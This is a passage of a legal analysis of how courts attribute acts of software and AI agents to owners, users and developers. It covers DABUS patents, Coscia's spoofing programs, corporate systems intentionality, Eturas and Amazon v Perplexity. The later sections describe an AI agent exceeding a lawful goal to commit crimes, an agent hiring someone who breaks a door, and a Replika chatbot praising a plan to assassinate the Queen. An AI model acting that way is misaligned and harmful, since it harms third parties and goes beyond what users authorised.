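When Thaler sought permission to appeal in London in 2025, his new lawyers made an argument that had not been raised earlier in the litigation. They said that if the law holds a master responsible for what a servant does, Thaler should be entitled to apply for a patent on what his machine devised. Tappin refused permission in a judgment also called *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). He dealt with the argument in a few lines, saying that he did not remember anyone making it before him and saw no real prospect that it would succeed.

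Courts have been quick to attribute a program's acts to its owner when those acts have harmed someone else. State Farm had to honour a policy that its computer had backdated, Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer, and a Munich court treated a summary that no one at Google had written as Google's own statement. The machine's role did not excuse any of these companies, yet Thaler got nothing because he said that a machine had done the inventing.

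Still, a company can gain rights through its software, not only duties. B2C2 won damages on contracts that its program had made without anyone at the company knowing, and in *Fleetpro* the judge was prepared to let Renault sue over a lie told to its computer. A contract gives each side both rights and duties, so a court could hardly hold a trader to the bad bargains its software made and deny it the good ones.

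One explanation is that the legal rules require different things. To make a contract or publish a statement, a company needs an outward act, which software can perform. The Patents Act requires someone to have *devised* something, and the American test expressly requires an idea in a human mind. An owner cannot acquire a machine's mental act if the law does not recognise the machine as having a mind. When the *Quoine* majority needed a state of mind, they looked for a human one and found it in the programmer. By his own account, Thaler had not built DABUS to solve any particular problem, so the same search would not have helped him. However, the German and Swiss judges were willing to consider what he had done before DABUS produced its ideas, and they did find a human inventor.

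The source of the right matters too. B2C2 could claim payment because the borrowers' accounts had been used in a trade under the exchange's terms. A patent binds everyone, and only a statute can create it. Judges developed the rules of contract and agency and can extend them to new machines. They have much less freedom when a statute lists who is entitled to a patent and ends the list with "and to no other person".

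The rule about masters and servants does not help Thaler's case either. Vicarious liability can make an employer responsible for an employee's acts, but it does not give the employer the employee's inventions, such as a gadget that a delivery driver invents in his garage at the weekend. The employer's right to inventions comes from a separate section of the Patents Act, with its own limits, and Thaler accepted that DABUS was not his employee.

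The judges did not rely on policy. Lord Kitchin said that whether the law should protect machine-made inventions was a policy question that was not before him, and the Japanese judges left it to legislators. But policy helps explain why the result has caused so little alarm. If nobody had been responsible for Air Canada's chatbot, the passenger would have borne the loss, and other companies would have had a reason to replace staff with software. If nobody owns the rights in a food container that DABUS designed, there is no victim, and anyone may make the container unless another patent covers it.

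### Ryan Abbott's case for the owner

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who represented Thaler in the British proceedings, thinks this overlooks the purpose of patents. In his 2020 book *The Reasonable Robot*, he argued that the law should not treat the same behaviour differently depending on whether a person or a machine does it. A machine does not need a reward, but the people who build inventive machines and pay to run them may. On this view, patents for the machines' output would encourage that investment and lead owners to publish inventions they might otherwise keep secret. The machine's owner would be the obvious one to hold the patent, as an employer often does now for an employee's invention.

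Thaler made related arguments in Japan. He said that because the Patent Act there aims to encourage inventions and so develop industry, judges should read it to cover AI inventions as far as possible. He also warned that requiring a human inventor would lead applicants to name people who had invented nothing. Such patents would be hard to cancel, because only the true inventor can complain of a stolen invention, and here there would be none. The judges accepted that these might be real problems with the existing law, but they did not think they could solve them through interpretation.

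The warning about false names is the strongest part of the case, because the British office has confirmed that it would not have questioned Thaler if he had named himself at the start. If applicants can satisfy the rule by not mentioning the machine, it does little to keep machine-made inventions free for everyone. It mainly disadvantages candid applicants and leaves the public register unreliable.

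The argument from incentives is harder to judge. If a system can design a better food container in an afternoon, its owner may not need a 20-year monopoly to justify the effort. New drugs are different, because most of the expense is in the years of trials after someone has identified the molecule, and a company may not pay for those trials if competitors can copy the result. Abbott's argument is therefore much stronger for some industries than for others. The Japanese judges observed that legislators would have to consider whether a patent for an AI invention should have the same content as an ordinary one. A legislature could choose a shorter term, or protect only inventions that need expensive testing, but a court interpreting the present Acts could not.

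No legislature in the countries where Thaler went to court appears to have taken this up. The British government consulted on the question and decided in 2022 to leave the law unchanged, after many experts doubted that AI could yet invent without human help, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *UK Decides AI Cannot Patent Inventions*. The patent lawyer Sarah Taylor predicts in Pinsent Masons' *High Court rejects new bid over Thaler’s AI invention patent* that Britain will have to return to the issue fairly soon, and says any change will need international agreement.

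The German and Swiss rulings could meet part of Abbott's concern without new legislation. If a modest human contribution is enough, a company that trains a system for a purpose and recognises a good result can truthfully name one of its staff as the inventor and describe how it used the AI. An owner who bought a general system, left it running and applied to patent whatever it produced would still have no inventor to name.

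## How is intent proved when software did the act?

Thaler told the patent office that no human had devised DABUS's designs, and he was refused patents because the law required a human inventor. A defendant accused of fraud or market manipulation has good reason to claim that no human intended what a program did, since these wrongs usually require human intent.

When software carried out the act, courts have looked for evidence of intent in what someone told the programmer to build, how the system works, and the decision to keep it running. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind, because the law uses it to allocate blame and manage risk.

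### Orders designed to disappear

Michael Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a commodity at a set price on a later date. In August 2011 he began using two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which he had commissioned from the programmer Jeremiah Park. The Seventh Circuit's judgment in his appeal, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes one round of trading in copper.

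Coscia's program offered five contracts for sale at 32755, slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. These gave the impression of rising demand, and the five contracts sold. Next the program did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and offering 184 for sale, first at 32770 and then at 32765, so that the price seemed to be falling. As soon as it had bought its five contracts, it cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks the programs repeated it tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

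Coscia's spoofing charge depended on whether he already meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them. He pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. His lawyer correctly told the jury that the orders were real and that anyone could have traded on them, as a few people did.

Park's testimony was the most direct evidence of what Coscia wanted. He said that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy", with large orders that would "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted a reaction from other traders' algorithms. He had therefore designed the large orders to avoid completion, and the program cancelled them in any of three situations:

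- a set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds;
- another trader had taken part of a large order; or
- the small order on the other side had gone through completely.

Any one of these rules could have an innocent purpose, since many traders let an order expire after a short time. Together they left a large order almost no chance of being filled. The order expired if nobody accepted it, and the program withdrew the rest once somebody accepted part of it. The judges contrasted this with lawful conditional orders, such as an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level. A trader who gives that instruction intends the sale to happen when the condition is met, but the judges said Coscia always intended to cancel. When a regulator had asked him why only the large orders followed these rules, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed", although he had commissioned the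 program himself.

The trading records matched the design. On the Chicago exchange, 35.61% of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones were. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

The judges upheld Coscia's convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud, and his three-year sentence. They were deciding only whether a rational jury could have convicted him on all the evidence, and said that no single piece of it necessarily proved spoofing. So *Coscia* does not establish that code alone can prove intent, although the three rules and the trading records would have made a strong case even without Park's testimony.

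The intent that mattered was the customer's, not the programmer's, and a programmer who builds what a customer orders may not share the customer's purpose. In *Quoine*, Boonen had written the software himself, so the judges did not need to separate the programmer's intent from the customer's. American prosecutors later charged Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer who had built a trading tool for another spoofer. In 2019 the trial judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

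### Reading a company's intentions from its procedures

Coscia worked with one programmer and gave him plain instructions. But in a large company, one team may write a procedure, another may automate it, and a third may watch the results, so that no one person intends the outcome. Under the usual rules of corporate attribution, a court has to find an individual whose state of mind counts as the company's. Bant and Faugno argue in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (2024) that this rewards companies whose directors know nothing, and that it makes less and less sense as automated processes replace staff. Diamantis had warned in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that unless the law adapts, companies will become increasingly immune from liability as algorithms take over decisions that employees used to make.

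Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes a different approach, *systems intentionality*, in *Catching the Corporate Conscience* and other works. She argues that a company shows its state of mind in its systems of conduct, policies and practices, and she and Faugno conclude that "corporations think through their systems". A *system of conduct* is a connected set of steps that produces a result, a *practice* is a habitual pattern of behaviour, and a *policy* expresses purposes and values more generally. A company has no natural mind or memory, so unless it acts at random, it can pursue a purpose only through such procedures.

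On this view, a judge works out the purpose and beliefs reflected in the procedure a company actually follows, whatever its handbook says, and does not have to guess what a manager was thinking. Bant and Faugno compare this to *construing*, the lawyer's word for deciding what a document means. The approach also applies to procedures without software, but it suits software well because a program is a set of steps that someone adopted to produce a result.

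The Law Commission considered the theory in 2022, when it reviewed corporate crime in England and Wales. It did not recommend the theory to the government but thought legislators might try it in particular offences. In January 2024 Bant and Faugno acknowledged that no court had yet endorsed it, although official inquiries into Australian casinos had used it. The High Court of Australia addressed the subject in August 2024.

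### The college that removed its checks

Captain Cook College sold online vocational courses. The Australian government paid the students' fees directly to the College, and each student owed the government the fees plus a 20% loan charge. Sales agents signed people up. The College knew that some agents misbehaved and that some of their recruits did not want the course, could not do it, or did not know they had enrolled.

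As safeguards, the College phoned new recruits and withdrew students, before their debt arose, if they had never taken part and could not be reached. It dropped both safeguards on 7 September 2015, when its market share was falling. Its profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9 million, according to Shepparton News (2024). The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, sued over the people who enrolled between 7 September and 18 December.

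Australian consumer law bans *unconscionable* conduct, meaning conduct so far outside accepted commercial standards that it offends conscience. The College argued that it could not have broken this rule unless it had intended the harm to happen. All seven judges of the High Court of Australia rejected its appeal in August 2024. The court's official summary, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), explains that the safeguards had reduced known risks, and that removing them left people with debts and no benefit in return. *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, reports that all the judges agreed that exposing people to the risk was enough to break the rule on these facts.

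Justices Gordon and Edelman went further and discussed what a company's system shows about its intention, both citing Bant's work. Justice Gordon reasoned that people design systems to achieve certain ends, so systems are "revealing of, and give effect to, corporate intention" (quoted in Australian Institute of Company Directors, *High Court confirms officers' liability in corporate wrongdoing*). In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (2024), an email discussion among private lawyers, Bant says the two judges' reasoning is general enough to apply across civil and criminal law.

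That may turn out to be right, but only two of the seven judges adopted reasoning that matches Bant's theory. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot did so in the only joint judgment, and the other five judges wrote separately. The ban on unconscionable conduct does not require intention, so the College would have lost even without a theory of how a company intends things. The case gives a later judge good support for inferring intent from a system, but the judge would not have to do so.

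The judges also had ordinary evidence of the College's motive. The trial judge found that it had made the changes to reverse its decline in the market, knowing that more unsuitable students would enrol and stay enrolled. Gageler and Jagot approved his remark that the case would have been "quite different" if the College had tried to protect people from its sales agents but misjudged how to do it. *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), a post on an Australian law blog, reproduces this part of their reasons. The same procedure could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on why the company adopted it, and a court may be unable to tell the reason from the procedure alone.

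Blake Wills, an employee of the College's parent company who ran the College for some of this time, was also liable, but on a stricter test. A person is "knowingly concerned" in a company's breach only if he knows the essential facts, and under earlier Australian decisions recklessness and negligence are not enough. Wills argued that he also had to know that the conduct was against conscience. The judges disagreed, because that is a legal description and not a fact. So a manager who knows that the company's chatbot tells customers they have no right to refunds they are owed could not escape liability by saying that he thought this was lawful. If he had no idea what it told them, he would probably not be liable, although the company might be.

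None of the College's decisions depended on autonomous software. Bant told Shepparton News that the ruling could extend to harms caused through AI, and Cheong and Zou suggest using the same "system of conduct" reasoning to deal with unfair results from contracts made by algorithm. The closest parallel would be an insurer whose software rejects one valid claim in ten. If, to save money, the insurer dismissed the staff who catch these errors, it would be making much the same decision as the College.

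### Effects that nobody chose

Productivity Partners, the company that ran the College, stressed in its written submissions that it "did not intend" the outcomes for which the lower courts had condemned it. This was a poor defence for the College, but it is a serious objection to any theory that infers intent from systems. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does with the example of buses, which carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, though nobody thinks a city runs them in order to emit it.

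In *Corporate Evil*, Bant criticises companies for passing off repeated wrongdoing as "a problem with the system" or an "administrative error". She argues that systems are inherently purposive. That is convincing when a company blames a procedure that it designed and profited from, but a system with a purpose can still have results that are not part of that purpose.

The College lost because it knew what would happen if it dropped the safeguards. The ACCC pointed out that unsuitable enrolments and misconduct by sales agents were already occurring regularly before it did so. English criminal law treats known effects similarly. Since *R v Woollin* (House of Lords, 1998), a jury may find that a defendant intended a result he did not want if he knew it was virtually certain to follow from what he did. A company that knows its software will wrongly reject some valid claims is in a much weaker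 position than one that has never found out.

The case is different when nobody foresaw the software's effect. Suppose an unnoticed formatting fault makes the insurer's software reject every claim from a customer with a hyphenated surname. A judge who looked only at the consistent results might conclude that the insurer meant to refuse these customers. Bant's approach does not require that conclusion, because a court can also consider the insurer's other procedures, including how it checks for errors and what it does when it finds one. The rejections are an accident at first, but if complaints about hyphenated names reach a manager for six months and the insurer changes nothing, the court can examine the human decision not to fix the fault.

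### A message in the booking system

In *Eturas* (2016), a case from Lithuania, the EU Court of Justice considered what it means to keep using a system. Many travel agencies sold holidays through the same online booking system, run by the company Eturas. In August 2009 Eturas sent them a message through the system's internal mail, announcing that the system would now cap online discounts at 3%. Eturas then changed the software to apply the cap automatically. An agency could still offer a customer a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps.

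EU law forbids competitors to replace competition with cooperation, even without a formal agreement. Lawyers call this informal cooperation a *concerted practice*. The Lithuanian competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies for such a practice. Some of the agencies said they had never read the message announcing the discount cap. They had not discussed discounts with one another through the system, and the software had applied the cap without any action by them.

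The Court first held that, because of the presumption of innocence, a national court could not infer from the sending of the message alone that an agency knew of it. If other objective and consistent evidence also suggested that the agency knew, the national court could presume that the agency had known since the day Eturas sent the message, but it had to let the agency rebut this. The agency could do so, for example, by proving that it had not received the message or had not opened that part of the system until later.

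An agency that did know could be presumed to have joined the concerted practice, because it had kept selling through a system that now limited everyone's discounts. It could rebut this presumption too, by publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it to the authorities, or producing other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving discounts above 3%. Because the agencies could not tell who else had received the message, a clear objection sent to Eturas might also be enough.

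An agency could therefore break the law by doing nothing, but only if it knew what the software was doing. This test gives knowledge more weight than a rule that makes everyone responsible for the systems they use. It also favours careless agencies over diligent ones, because an agency that never opens its messages has a defence. The Court limited this advantage by letting judges infer knowledge from surrounding evidence, and an agency that deliberately left the message unopened would be hard to believe if it denied knowing.

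The defence that nobody opened the message will become harder to apply if agencies let AI agents read their mail. If an AI agent opened the message, noted the cap and adjusted the agency's prices without telling anyone, the system's records would show that the agency had received and used the information, but no employee would have known. *Eturas* does not settle that case. A judge could reasonably hold that a business which delegates its correspondence to software knows what the software has read, much as a company is generally treated as knowing what its staff learn at work. But that would be a new rule of attribution, and the presumption of innocence would weigh against creating it by inference.

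### When an AI agent hires people to commit a crime

Most serious crimes require proof of a guilty mind, and criminal courts cannot treat the software's output as the company's own, as *Moffatt* did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines how this affects AI agents that recruit people. An AI agent with a user's credit card can already hire workers through freelance platforms, and one platform, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose. Krook quotes a RentAHuman advertisement that asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man named David at the door of a club in Barcelona. Each step in a burglary or fraud might look just as harmless to the person hired to do it.

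The study is a legal analysis of three invented cases, not an experiment:

- A user gives an AI agent a lawful goal, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime.
- The user is anonymous, and nobody knows what they intended.
- A user tells a team of AI agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people to carry it out.

In all three cases, Krook assumes that an AI system cannot have a guilty mind and that the hired workers, whom he calls *taskers*, may not know they are taking part in a crime. He concludes that it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible.

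Under the ordinary rules, the gap is wider in some of these cases than in others. In the third case the user is liable, because they wanted the crime and gave instructions for it. Passing the instructions through several AI agents may make them harder to trace, but it does not change what the user intended. That conclusion assumes that investigators can identify the user and recover the instructions. If they cannot, the third case becomes the second, in which somebody may well be guilty but the police cannot find them or show what they wanted. The first case is the hardest, because the user never wanted a crime. Nobody is guilty unless the user knew of the risk or a tasker realised what was going on.

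If an AI agent were a person, it would often be guilty as an *accessory*, someone who intentionally encourages or assists another's crime. Slight encouragement can be enough. English judges have given the example of replying "oh goody" to a man who says he is going to kill his wife. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". Police later arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not consider whether the company behind it was responsible. Chail was guilty himself, so the crime did not go unpunished. To convict the company as an accessory, prosecutors would have had to prove that someone there intended to encourage him.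 In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing somebody's crime is evidence of that intention but cannot replace proof of it.

### Innocent agents and reckless users

The doctrine of *innocent agency* applies when someone commits a crime through a person who does not know what they are doing. If a man gives a nurse poison labelled as medicine and she gives it to the patient, he is guilty of murder as though he had given it himself, and she is not guilty because she had no reason to suspect. The same reasoning fits Krook's third case, in which an AI agent hires a courier to collect a parcel of stolen phones. If the courier believes it is an ordinary delivery, he is innocent like the nurse, and the user who planned the theft is guilty like the poisoner. The courier is no longer an innocent agent if he guesses the truth, or suspects it and avoids asking.

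It makes little difference that an AI agent stands between the user and the courier, because a court could treat the agent as a tool, as the judges in *Coscia* treated the defendant's programs without discussion. Mukherjee and Chang draw on innocent agency to make a more ambitious proposal. They would have courts treat an AI system's pursuit of a goal as evidence of the intent of the people who shaped it, its predictions as evidence of what they foresaw, and its safety features as evidence of the care they took. This would help a prosecutor whose defendant had given vague instructions to a system he had carefully set up for fraud. It would help less in Krook's first case, because the AI agent may have adopted the criminal method by itself. Innocent agency attributes the act to the person behind it, but prosecutors must still prove that this person had a guilty mind.

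For some crimes, proof of recklessness is enough. Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to recover unpaid rent and gives it a budget to hire people. He has seen a report that the same product once sent men to threaten a debtor, and he switches off the setting that requires his approval for each hire. The agent hires a man who breaks down the tenant's door. The landlord never wanted this, but criminal damage can be committed recklessly, and the report and the changed setting are good evidence that he knew of the risk. Like the cancellation rules in *Coscia*, the setting records a choice that a person made before the event.

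Some offences require more than recklessness. If the man took the tenant's television instead, the landlord would not be guilty of theft, which requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive the owner permanently. Where recklessness is enough, the landlord must still have been aware of a risk of this kind of harm. Knowing in a general way that AI agents make mistakes, as most people do, is unlikely to be enough, just as OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT invents things did not make it reckless about the false story concerning Walters. A user who had read nothing and kept the default settings would probably be acquitted. In the civil case *Amazon v Perplexity*, the parties dispute whose act it is when an AI agent enters an account.

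Krook proposes new offences to fill the gap. Users and taskers would be strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge, developers would be strictly liable if their systems harm the public or create systemic risks, and knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be an offence. He rejects punishing the AI system itself as impractical. The offence of bypassing safeguards is the easiest proposal to defend, because it punishes a deliberate act that leaves a record. Strict liability for taskers is much harder to justify. A tasker sees only one small part of a plan, and could be convicted without proof of knowledge despite having had the least chance of finding out what the AI agent was doing.

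## When an AI agent acts for a user, is the act the user's or the maker's?

When somebody asks an AI agent to buy a blender, the user chooses the task and the developer's model determines most of the steps. If a third party objects to one of those steps, the user and the developer can each say the other was responsible. Courts have ruled differently in two cases that began in the same federal trial court in California. In *Amazon v Perplexity*, an appeals court held in August 2026 that a shopping agent's visits to Amazon were the user's acts. In *Mobley v Workday*, the trial judge has let job applicants sue the developer of hiring software as the legal agent of the employers who used it.

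### An assistant in the customer's account

Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer like Chrome or Safari. It includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A user who has logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find a product. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

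Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Browsers usually identify themselves to websites with a short label called a *user-agent string*, but Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active. Amazon alleges that Comet sent Chrome's label instead, according to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawsuits. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025.

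Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal American statute against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access it had, obtained information by doing so, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The CFAA also creates crimes, so how judges interpret its words in civil cases applies to prosecutions too. Amazon added a claim under a similar California statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one.

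On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a *preliminary injunction*, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces her reasoning to *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a rival site, had sent promotional messages through Facebook members' accounts with their consent, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held that Power needed permission from both the members and Facebook. The judges compared Facebook to a bank, which may turn away a man who arrives with a shotgun to open a friend's safe deposit box, even if the friend lent him the key.

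Judge Chesney's order barred Perplexity's agents from customers' accounts and required the company to destroy the data it had collected through them. The order was stayed while Perplexity appealed.

### Whose purpose did the Assistant carry out?

Perplexity argued that access means entering a computer system, and that its own computers had never entered Amazon's. Amazon sent a page to the user's browser, and the Assistant read what was already on the user's screen. Perplexity compared this to Safari filling in a shopper's address at the checkout. Amazon replied that no ordinary browser feature decides where to go next. Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for moving around the store, and Perplexity had described the Assistant as working like an efficient human shopper. On that view, the Assistant's acts were Perplexity's.

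Both views are plausible, and they rest on different people's states of mind. The user meant to access her own account and may not have known that Amazon objected to the software. Perplexity knew about the objection, but its machines never contacted Amazon's. Amazon's claim would have been much simpler if the same person had accessed the account and known that Amazon objected.

On 4 August 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously set the injunction aside. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) summarises the opinion, written by Judge Milan Smith. He reasoned that the statute's word "whoever" refers to a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one accessing Amazon. He took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v United States*, a 2021 Supreme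 Court decision in which it meant entering a computer system or part of one. By that definition, the user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The first of these steps does not settle who accessed Amazon. The federal definition of "whoever" that Judge Smith quoted includes companies, so Perplexity could have done so, using the Assistant as its tool. The second step decided the case, and it depended on the route the data took.

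Judge Smith also found support in the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading would have stretched a statute about hacking and might have made ordinary users criminally liable as accomplices to Perplexity's entry into their own accounts.

The reasoning is weaker on the California statute, because that statute also covers a person who *causes* access. It is easier to argue that Perplexity's servers caused the Assistant to open a page than that they accessed Amazon themselves. The judges accepted that the state's definition of access may be broader, but said the question was still which person accessed Amazon or caused the access, and gave the same answer.

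They also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Its expert could not fully reproduce the security risks Amazon described, and a shopper who disliked the results would probably blame the Assistant she had chosen.

The ruling is narrow, and the judges stated its limits. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Judge Smith wrote, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The judges were predicting whether Amazon was likely to win, on the evidence available early in the case. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and whether, on other facts, it might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. In a footnote they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), another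 law firm's commentary, notes that they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation.

### Who chose the clicks?

Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant remains. The user typed one request, and Perplexity's system worked out what to do with it. But choosing the steps is different from taking them, as when a person rings a helpline and clicks wherever the adviser tells her. She has entered the website herself, although she chose none of the clicks. A Comet user is further removed, since she doesn't click either and may not be looking at the screen. The judges answered that, on this evidence, the Assistant depended on the user's direction as well as on the servers, and only the user's machine reached Amazon.

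So a great deal depends on where the software runs. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that this cannot last, because AI companies increasingly run agents on their own computers. OpenAI, for example, has said that its ChatGPT agent works on its own virtual computer. If the same user made the same request to such an agent, the developer's machine would contact Amazon, and the developer might become the one accessing it, even though nobody's choices had changed.

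Wu would have courts presume that an agent carrying out its user's task shares the user's right to use the website, unless the website shows that the developer was using the visit for its own purposes. Orin Kerr, an American law professor, proposed a similar test for shared passwords in 2016 and applied it to this case before the ruling. Under Kerr's test, someone who borrows a login is authorised only while acting as the account holder's agent. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) gives the example of a man who lends an employee his house key to feed the pets.

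Both tests would probably favour Perplexity, since there is no evidence so far that it used shoppers' sessions for anything except shopping. Amazon's refusal also matters much less under these tests than Facebook's did in *Power Ventures*. Wu replies that Amazon can close the accounts of customers who break its terms, and does not appear to have closed the account of anyone using the Assistant. He adds that Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops on other companies' websites.

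The law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what developers do behind the scenes. If a developer does enough, the act becomes its own, but nobody has yet defined how much is enough. He recalls *Ticketmaster v RMG* (2007), in which a company supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce tickets, and apparently relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against the company, not just the brokers. Goldman also asks where the new ruling leaves users, since Amazon could in principle sue them if they are the ones accessing it.

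A user in that position may have trouble proving what happened. The request she typed may be in her account, but HaystackID notes that much of the record of what the agent did afterwards can be stored on the developer's servers and subject to its deletion rules. She would then need the developer's records to defend an act attributed to her.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The lawsuit continues before Judge Chesney, and Amazon can seek Perplexity's records and try to show the degree of control that the appeal judges said might matter.

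### The software company as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used screening software from Workday, an American business software company. He says he received no offers. The software scores and sorts applicants, and he claims that it disadvantages people because of their race, age or disability. Workday supplied the software to the employers but was never his prospective employer itself.

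Three federal employment discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Mobley based his claim against Workday on those definitions, which *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay on his theory, cites. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim to proceed. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to Workday a traditional part of an employer's work, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the ruling depended largely on how far the software, as Mobley described it, made the decisions. His case would have been much weaker if the program had merely applied an employer's own criteria.

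The legal agent here is Workday, not its software. Workday can agree to take on part of a customer's work, and it can pay damages. Judge Lin therefore did not need to treat a program as a person, and her ruling does not conflict with the Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool. The cases differ in what the developer was doing. Mobley alleged that Workday took over a job that belonged to the employers, whereas Perplexity helped a user do something in her own account. The rulings also differ in who can be sued. Under the agency theory, an applicant can sue Workday as well as the employer, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling left Amazon with only its own customers to sue under the federal and Californian hacking statutes.

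Mobley does not have to prove intent, because his surviving claims are for *disparate impact*, which means that a practice neutral on its face falls more heavily on a protected group. Labor and Employment Law Insights, a law firm's blog, reports that Judge Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. She therefore attributed a role to Workday, but not a state of mind. The CFAA requires *intentional* access, which her reasoning would not by itself establish.

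At this stage the judge assumes that the allegations are true, but Mobley will still have to prove that employers did hand over the decisions. This may vary by employer, since some can switch the AI features on and off. He will also have to show that the software produced the disparity, because an employer whose own requirements exclude older applicants would produce one with any software. Workday could then try to justify the screening as related to the jobs.

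In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of other rejected applicants aged 40 and over, a group that may run to millions, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age statute protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have said the same, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In Bussing's view (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, 2026), a ruling in March left the lawsuit largely where it was, though the argument could return on appeal. On 22 June Judge Lin dismissed part of a revised complaint but kept the claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from there, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And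 Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). No court appears to have decided yet whether the software discriminated against anybody.

### What agency law offers

In law, an agent must consent to act for the principal and under her control, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as able to consent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", because they cannot hold rights or owe duties.

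The company behind the AI agent can be an agent in law. Wu says that the developer, not the code, holds authority and can exceed it. A given developer may or may not have agreed to act for its users. A firm that sells a satnav does not become the driver's agent, but a company that takes a user's instructions, carries them out on its own computers and reports back looks much more like a travel agent. A sentence in its terms denying that it is the user's agent would not settle the question.

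The rule on the scope of an agent's authority applies to AI agents without much difficulty. An agent may do what the principal asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. If a user tells an AI agent to reorder dog food, logging in and picking a delivery slot are incidental to that task, but changing the account password is not.

Apparent authority fits less well, as the case of the £45 water filter suggested. A human assistant cannot create it just by claiming it, so if she falsely tells a supplier that her boss has approved an order, her word alone does not bind him. If an AI agent sends the same message, a court that regards the agent as a tool may treat the message as the boss's own, which would leave him less protected than if he had used a legal agent.

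Calling an AI agent a tool tends to increase its user's liability under contracts but reduce her liability for accidental harm. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's carelessness, whereas someone whose tool injures a stranger is generally liable only if she was careless herself. Treating the agent as a tool would also reduce developers' liability for accidents, unless a claimant could show that they had been careless.

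Agency law also covers agents who pursue their own business. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master is not liable for an accident if the servant was on "a frolic of his own". Wu uses this idea to decide when a developer becomes the person accessing a website. If Perplexity used a shopper's login to copy Amazon's prices for its own product, Perplexity would be the one accessing the site. The test works because a company's purposes can differ from its user's. It gives no clear answer when an AI agent pursues the user's task by a method that neither the user nor the developer wanted.

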